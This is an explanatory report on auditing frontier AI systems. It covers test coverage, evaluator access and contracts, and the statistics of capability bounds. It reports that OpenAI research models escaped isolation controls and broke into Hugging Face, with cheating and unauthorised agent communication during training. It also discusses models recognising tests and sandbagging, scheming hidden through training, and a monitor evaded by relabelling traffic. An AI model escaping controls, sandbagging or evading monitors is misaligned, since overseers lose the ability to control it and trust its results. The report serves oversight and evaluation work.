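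Configuration drift occurs when the system changes around an unchanged model. Within days of an audit, the company may add a tool, relax a filter or begin sending some users' requests to another model. The same problem arises if the auditor tests a trial setup that never matched the product. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. These signatures should expose a swapped model, but they might not reveal a looser filter.

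Safety can also be non-compositional, meaning that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack in one conversation, but a user could split the plan into innocent-looking questions, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls, so testing the model alone can overstate the product's risk.

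Boundary mismatch is a security problem. A company may protect its public interface well but leave its weights or training systems exposed, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the product's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft. An auditor who lists only the company's intended uses will omit stolen weights, which belong in the coverage table as a separate regime with no safeguards and unlimited further training.

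### The Hugging Face incident as a gap in coverage

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, running under reduced safeguards. A coverage table would list these conditions as "research model, internal testing, safeguards reduced, several agents", and tests of OpenAI's public products would not have covered them.

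Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's findings support this timing. Cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model, and the earliest sign dates from May. OpenAI also had no plan to release the model, so a rule requiring tests before release would never have applied.

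Apollo Research had made a more general case on July 5, before the break-in. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a tendency towards scheming may appear midway through training, and that later training may hide it without removing it. By the end of training, a scheming model could pass every test if it chose carefully when to scheme and nobody could follow its reasoning. Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. They could do this work during training, so it need not delay a release.

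Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and accepts that some scheming might go unnoticed at every stage. It also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. Its claim about final checkpoints seems right for the July incident, but it is less clear that earlier testing would have prevented the incident. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Outside evaluators might have seen the same signs and had the same trouble alerting the right people.

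The incident also shows a problem with the bounding argument. Testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do at its most dangerous, and this creates dangerous conditions inside the company. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a post that Axios quotes. The table therefore needs separate rows for internal testing, including the controls that contain the model during the test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the episode probably falls outside the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

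OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators now cover some of these earlier stages. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work across training, evaluations and internal deployment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training and that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will see only selected models, so a coverage table would also need to list the ones it won't see.

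### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the 2010s, car regulators learned how badly a narrow test can mislead. They then approved cars mainly through laboratory tests, in which a car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The European cycle covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew the pattern in advance and could tune their engines to it.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, compared the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions with the legal limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both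 passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the instruments or diesel engines in general.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised laboratory emissions tests. The software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only when it detected a test. The accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

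European regulators had started work on a road test before the scandal, and they made it compulsory for new car models in September 2017. A car now carries portable instruments through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. At first, new diesel models could emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. Regulators later cut the multiple to 1.5. The road test still leaves out temperatures and altitudes beyond set ranges, but a manufacturer can no longer prepare for one exact sequence of speeds.

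AI testers can draw tasks, tools and budgets at random from agreed ranges instead of using one published setup. This would help even if nobody cheats, because engineers who optimise a product for one test have little reason to care how it performs under other conditions.

The problem of models recognising tests also applies to capability thresholds. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that every evaluation assumes that a system's behaviour in testing is informative about its effects in use. It reproduces a case in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. A model that deliberately does badly on a capability test could appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

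Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible. But an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company that built it intending this, and an auditor could interview every engineer, get honest answers and still not find the problem.

The road measurements also worked because a diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides on every trip. A model's ability to help design a weapon may never appear in ordinary use, and waiting until it does would be dangerous. Watching real use is a good way to catch frequent behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, but it provides little evidence about a rare and dangerous skill. The West Virginia researchers could also get a Passat without Volkswagen's permission, whereas nobody outside an AI company can get an unreleased model without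 the company's permission.

### When to retire a result and test again

An AI product can change within days, so a test result may soon stop applying to it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has suggested testing again when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, when a developer makes a significant change to a system, or when outside research lets users get more from it. Its examples of system changes include new tools, training for a specific field, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and a service that lets customers train the model.

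These changes don't void the same results:

| Change | Results to retire | Results that usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains the model further | "Below" findings, if applied to the new version | Findings about the earlier checkpoint |
| Model gains a tool, a longer context window or a larger budget | "Below" findings that treated the old setup as the most capable | "Crossed" findings |
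| Developer changes a filter | Findings with that filter on | Findings with safeguards off |
| Outsider publishes a better harness | "Below" findings for every model it works with | "Crossed" findings |
| Test answers leak into training data | "Crossed" findings based only on that test's score | "Below" findings |

A finding that a model is below a threshold generally goes out of date sooner than a finding that it has crossed one, because most changes add ability or reveal ability the model already had. Leaked test answers are the exception, since they make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI worried that this had happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

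Auditors can't rerun every test after each small update, so a sensible rule is to retest when a change could plausibly close the gap between the last result and the threshold. Anthropic's score of 55.8% for Opus 5.5, against a cutoff of 85%, leaves more room for minor updates than a score of 80% would. A quick general benchmark can signal when to retest. The older result can stand for a while if an update barely moves the benchmark score, but a jump means rerunning the longer tests. This signal is less reliable for a narrow skill, because a model could improve at virology without improving much in general.

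Some checks should also be repeated on a schedule. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring filters and other settings continuously. Each "tested" mark in a coverage table should therefore have an expiry date, along with the list of changes that would void it sooner. If nobody repeats the test by that date, the regime goes back to "untested", and so does every regime whose "inferred" mark depended on it.

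## Agreeing access, independence and the right to publish

An auditor often has to mark a regime "untested" because of its contract with the company. If the company hasn't agreed to share a research model or a set of test records, the auditor can't examine them. The two sides therefore need to agree on access, independence and publication before testing starts.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found flaws in them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so anyone could hide an agent's traffic by changing a single setting to relabel it. METR thought some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's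 infrastructure.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, which let them describe what the agents had done. They couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't rerun it to test their explanations, and they couldn't look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

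### Four kinds of access

Auditors usually describe access by how far they can see into a model, with a separate category for documents and people.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | "The model did this", or "we tried for three weeks and it didn't" |
| Grey-box | See some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | "The model we tested is the one the public uses" |
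| White-box | Read the weights and internal activity, and train the model further | "We trained it for this task and it still fell short" |
| Outside-the-box | Read documents, code and test records, and question staff | "The company ran this test on this version before release" |

Black-box access is enough to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, but not to conclude firmly that it hasn't. An auditor who sees only a model's answers can't easily tell whether it is unable to do a task or is deliberately doing badly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to investigate this using the model's internals. But even an auditor with complete access to one model needs records and interviews to find out about a second model that the company didn't mention, or to check whether staff followed the release procedure.

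When METR (2026) reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can find a bad argument by reading such records, but if a badly designed test produced a wrong score, the same wrong score would appear in every document.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat model access, information and time as separate matters, because outside evaluators often have too little of all three. An auditor who has the full weights for four days may learn less than one who has black-box access for two months.

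The labels are also imprecise. The basic package that Brundage and colleagues call black-box includes the model's written reasoning and a way to switch off its filters, neither of which an ordinary customer gets. A contract should therefore list what the auditor will receive rather than rely on a label.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

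| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, interviews across teams | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
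| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could have missed an ability that requires sophisticated elicitation, or a model the company never disclosed. It would also miss deliberate concealment, because it accepts most of what the company tells it.

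At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It might report that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for this model. It should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But it assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

An AAL-3 auditor might report that it can see every major training run and that records of computing use show no undisclosed run above an agreed size. It could still miss a very elaborate deception, such as one that used sabotaged monitoring tools or several parties working together. At AAL-4, the auditor could tell whether a company had kept to its restrictions even if the company had tried hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade". The remaining gaps would be evasion methods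 nobody has thought of and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

An audit's level on the scale limits what a company can reasonably claim about capability thresholds. An AAL-1 audit can support the claim that a particular model is below the threshold under the tested conditions, but not that none of the company's models has crossed it, because the auditor doesn't know which models exist. That broader claim only becomes reasonable at about AAL-3.

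### Whether the estimates have held

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is feasible, but evaluators don't always get the access it requires. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra, well short of the few weeks expected at AAL-1.

The estimate for AAL-2 seems to have been somewhat optimistic. METR came closest in the first half of 2026, but neither of its two projects was a months-long examination of one company's practices. It spent three weeks at Anthropic and covered only part of the monitoring system. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies each shared their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited reasoning. METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, appears to offer the access that AAL-2 requires.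 If the team stays for several months and reproduces some of Anthropic's tests, the first AAL-2 audit will have come about half a year later than estimated.

AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. Its auditors need authority to look at anything and payment from someone other than the company, and the agreements companies have signed so far fail to meet at least the first requirement. Brundage and colleagues made this date conditional on large investments starting soon, and described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

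The estimated audit costs may be too low for some work. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood spent roughly $400,000 on AI services to analyse the Hugging Face material. That sum excludes salaries, yet it already falls within the estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit. However, the investigation covered 1.2 million messages between agents, which is not typical of an audit.

### Reviewing whether a company followed its own framework

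A company can also ask an outsider to check whether it has kept the commitments in its safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each of several choices about such reviews, including who conducts them, what evidence the reviewer considers and what the public learns.

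The best reviewer depends on what the company promised. An accounting or law firm knows how to trace a decision through a company's records, but it may not be able to tell whether a test of a model's ability to design viruses was sound. A specialist evaluator has the opposite problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors with the skills it lacks.

The easiest evidence to get is the company's own written statements. A stronger review would use release checklists, decision records and test logs, then interview staff to find out whether practice matches the documents. OpenAI's records should show when it turned on its Critical safeguards for Astra. But finding out when Astra first met the threshold requires new tests on old checkpoints, so even a compliance review can need access to models.

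Disclosure can range from a bare statement that a review took place to a full account of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement may falsely reassure readers, who could take participation as a sign that the company passed.

A compliance review is a poor substitute for testing capabilities, because most frameworks are vague enough that a company could follow them perfectly. But only a compliance review directly checks whether a company carried out the assessments it promised.

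### Designs for embedded evaluation

Three proposals and policies from 2026 deal with how evaluators should work inside a company. The most detailed comes from Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI. They want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asks for more, the company should agree or give a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would stay permanently, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious disputes would go to the board.

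The second comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for evaluators. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They ask for access equal to that of "highly privileged employees", except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They pay more attention than Charnock and colleagues to what happens when evaluators disagree or cause offence. They want companies to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. They also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

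OpenAI's published principles mostly concern how evaluators should describe a test. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods and the checks on the results. For embedded work, OpenAI announced in November that assessors would get access "based on what each evaluation needs".

That phrase departs from the other two designs. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator sees everything relevant unless the company can justify an exception. Under OpenAI's approach, the two sides agree on a question and the company gives the evaluator the material needed to answer it. This protects more secrets and may be adequate for the agreed question, but the evaluator has little chance of learning that the question left something out.

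Deep access also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks a capability threshold. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how companies monitor their internal agents, restrict them and test whether models are aligned with human intentions, though they want later assessments to go further. An evaluator could assess those three areas well without testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon.

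### The contracts since October

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. According to Reuters, first-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has so far. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

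OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and another research lab, Transluce, on November 16. Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four, thanks to the announcement that thezvi quotes. Here is how they compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about scheming |
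| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Models that OpenAI hasn't selected, and information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Encouraged to talk to METR | OpenAI approves contacts in advance |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

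Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a test, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can't reveal what the engineer said. It can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a good deal of influence over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

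Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR story, Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

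The other agreements are narrower or harder to judge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but these points come from the announcements. Goodfire will publish what it discovers, but ITPro notes that the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role more like a contractor's than an auditor's.

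Narrow access can still produce useful findings. METR's *Updates* records that one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published this work on October 22, before OpenAI announced the November agreements.

### Who pays the evaluator

The obvious first safeguard is to pay evaluators the same whatever they find, as both Charnock and colleagues and the signatories of the open letter ask. Brundage and colleagues don't think this goes far enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is critical. They also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%, but few companies build advanced AI, so specialist auditors might struggle to stay below that cap.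 Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and people who move between auditor and company should wait for a cooling-off period.

METR takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but does accept model access and free tokens. It raises money elsewhere, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. This gives it unusual freedom to criticize developers, but it still depends on them for access. A company that disliked one report could decline to share its next model.

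Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is directly funding evaluation work by Accenture, an existing business partner. The open letter's signatories would rule out an evaluator with such significant commercial ties. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic itself expects evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. Accenture's role seems to conflict with this condition, unless Anthropic applies it only to some evaluators.

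Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit. Donations have worked for METR, but it is less clear that they could support enough auditors for the whole industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

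Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. A company can pick a friendly evaluator without paying it anything, so disclosing payments doesn't fully reveal any bias.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to the NPR story *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026).

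Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang warned that the remaining staff would learn from the dismissals not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

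OpenAI rejected this account. In an October 9 statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but didn't say how. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the letter's call to preserve the ability to monitor models.

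Outsiders can't determine from this evidence who is right, but in both accounts the dispute involved contact with people outside the company. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter allege that the three shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

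Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it in November as one of four assessors, though for a smaller assessment than METR wanted. The effect on staff is harder to measure. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. If he is right, an evaluator could get every interview its contract guarantees and still learn little from staff.

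With a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, engineers would know which conversations are safe, and a company could cite the rule if it dismissed someone for breaking it. Charnock and colleagues also want contracts to preserve whistleblowing rights and to protect evaluators who report serious concerns to the authorities.

### Why developers limit access, and how evaluators respond

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. The details that explain why a model behaves dangerously may also explain why it is better than a competitor's, and an evaluator who works at several companies could carry them from one to another. Someone working on site may also see secrets by accident. Lawyers worry that once a company has shared an incident report, a court could order its disclosure. Tests on live systems can set off false alarms or interrupt other work.

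Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they did not access anything sensitive.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that developers may choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, according to the risk and the assessors' qualifications. This is sensible when a company wants help with a particular test, but less suitable for checking a company's declaration, because the company would decide how closely its own claim is examined.

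Most of the proposed safeguards aim to let evaluators see secrets without being able to take them away. Evaluators can work in the company's offices on its laptops, while the company logs what they open and forbids them to take copies home. Brundage and colleagues borrow from company mergers the idea of a "clean team", a small group that sees the confidential material and takes no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Evaluators may need only a random sample of the training data, since the commercial danger comes mainly from sharing the data in bulk. METR (2026) describes its own precautions, such as limiting logins to approved devices and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

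Software could eventually reduce the need for trust. The nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. They have used it only on small systems that aren't in production.

These measures protect well against leaks but do little about fear of embarrassment, which can also lead a company to refuse access. Charnock and colleagues therefore want contracts to limit redactions to defined kinds of sensitive information, and evaluators to state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues go further and think an auditor should count a refusal against the company if it has no good reason, as financial auditors already do, and that there should be a fair process for settling disagreements. If a company denies that its model has crossed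 a threshold, the auditor would then decline to endorse any claim that depends on the hidden regime.

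## Testing whether a model is below a capability threshold

Once an auditor has access to a model, checking a developer's claim that it is below a threshold takes five steps:

1. Confirm that the model being tested is the one in the declaration.
2. Reproduce a sample of the developer's tests.
3. Add private tests that the developer hasn't seen.
4. Increase elicitation until the scores stop rising.
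5. State an upper bound on what the model could do.

Confirming the model and reproducing tests mainly catch mistakes in the developer's report. The remaining steps address the harder problem that a model may be more capable than its scores suggest, even if every reported score is accurate.

### Confirming the model and reproducing tests

One product name can cover several versions of a model with different capabilities. In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about a month apart, and the later one did better on the same simulated attack. An auditor with access to the weights can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash in the company's release records. The auditor should compute the hash personally or watch someone do it, since a company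 could report the expected hash for a different file. The hash covers only the weights, so the auditor also has to record the harness, the standing instructions and the filters.

The auditor can then regrade some of the developer's saved answers, rerun some of the tests, or both. Regrading takes little work and catches scoring errors. If 5% of the grades are wrong and the auditor regrades 50 answers at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 92%. But the auditor can't tell from regrading that the test software cut the model off early, because the saved answers will look like ordinary failures. The auditor has to rerun the test to catch that problem.

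A rerun rarely gives the same score. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score will fall between about 40 and 60 in 95% of runs. If a developer reported 55 and the auditor gets 49, the developer hasn't necessarily misstated anything. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference would need an explanation.

### Adding private tests

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen, and to protect those criteria from gaming. A private test helps with both. The developer can't have tuned the model to it, and its answers are less likely to be in the training data.

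A private test can also mislead if it is impossible to pass, because every model will then look safe. Before relying on a model's failure, the auditor should have a skilled person, or a model known to be capable, complete the task with the same tools. This check, called a positive control, shows that success was possible.

Faulty tasks are common enough to affect real measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined how often AI agents succeed at research tasks inside OpenAI. He adjusted the company's figures upwards because agents sometimes fail when researchers give them ambiguous or unsolvable requests, or when their tools break, and these failures aren't evidence that the model lacks the skill.

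### Why a failed attempt proves less than a success

When a model breaks into a test network, the auditor can usually conclude that it can do so under those conditions. The main alternatives are that the model cheated, had already seen the answer, or got lucky. An auditor can investigate the first two by reading the record of the attempt.

A model that fails a task may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of budget, had a broken tool, misread the instructions, refused, had bad luck, or failed on purpose. Auditors can rule out some of these causes by checking the record of the attempt, and they can make bad luck a less likely explanation by running more attempts.

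A model can also fail before it reaches the part of the task that the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the equipment. AISI warned that this failure didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking operational technology. To test that, an auditor would have to start the model past the office network.

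### Increasing elicitation until scores stop rising

An auditor trying to bring out a model's full ability can reasonably stop at a plateau, where further effort adds little.

Auditors need to raise the computing budget in large steps, because gains often depend on the factor by which the budget grows. Going from 10 million to 11 million tokens may produce no visible gain, while going to 100 million produces a large one. An auditor might sensibly raise the budget tenfold at a time and stop when an increase adds less than two percentage points to the score, provided they run enough trials to measure a change that small.

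A score can still plateau below the model's real limit. If the harness loses early findings after a few hours, a larger budget won't help, and the score will level off until someone gives the model a better way to keep notes. An auditor should therefore check for a plateau with at least two different harnesses. A score can also level off because the model has solved every task, in which case the test is too easy to give an upper bound.

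In some tests, performance doesn't level off before the test ends. In AISI's network tests, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The auditor then has to decide how much a realistic attacker would spend. If the threshold covers a criminal with a few thousand dollars, the auditor can stop testing at slightly more than that amount. If it covers governments, the auditor may not be able to afford testing at the relevant budget, which would leave the result undetermined.

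### Stating an upper bound

Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. Its true success rate could be zero, or it could be 10% and the model failed all ten times by chance. To estimate the highest plausible success rate, the auditor finds the rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time.

If the chance of success per attempt is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

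*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails every attempt at a task, auditors can calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound on its chance of success per attempt. The bound is one-sided because they only want to know how high that chance could be. It is 26% after ten failures and 9.5% after thirty. For larger numbers of attempts, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Even a small chance per attempt can matter if people try often. A model with a 5% chance of success each time has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Here is what different numbers of straight failures can exclude:

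| Failures in a row | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, if the bound is the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 5% |

An auditor who wants 95% confidence that a user with 20 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success must run 1,169 attempts and see no successes. This is feasible when each attempt costs a few dollars, but usually not when each takes a day and 100 million tokens.

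These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often wrong. A 5% success rate across a set of tasks could mean that the model has a 5% chance on each one, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. Retrying a task raises the chance of solving it only in the first case. Running each task several times lets an auditor tell the two apart.

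Repeated attempts also help an attacker only if they can tell when one has succeeded, so the 64% figure is more worrying for hacking than for biology. A hacker knows at once when an exploit works, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions might need weeks to find out, and could run out of materials before the twentieth attempt.

The upper bound accounts only for random variation in the tested setup. An auditor who thinks a better harness could double the success rate should say so and explain why next to the bound, since no formula gives that margin. A fair conclusion might be: "The model failed all 30 attempts at this task with up to 100 million tokens each. In this setup, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 9.5%. Scores on easier tasks were still rising with token budget, so we can't give a bound for larger budgets."

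### The UK simulated network attack

AISI's other simulated attack, "The Last Ones", is a good test of this arithmetic. It has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

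A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

These are the exact 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates on The Last Ones:

| Checkpoint | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
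|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

Both results show that Mythos Preview can take over this network, but they don't establish how reliably either checkpoint does so. Both intervals include 50%, so if a threshold required success in half of all attempts, ten runs couldn't settle whether either checkpoint was above or below it.

The doubling from three to six is also weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed roughly 42 runs per checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Cooling Tower strengthens the case for improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed that range and the earlier one couldn't.

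A confidence interval also doesn't account for differences between the test and a real attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. But the budget limit probably reduced the model's performance. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself after gaining access to the network.

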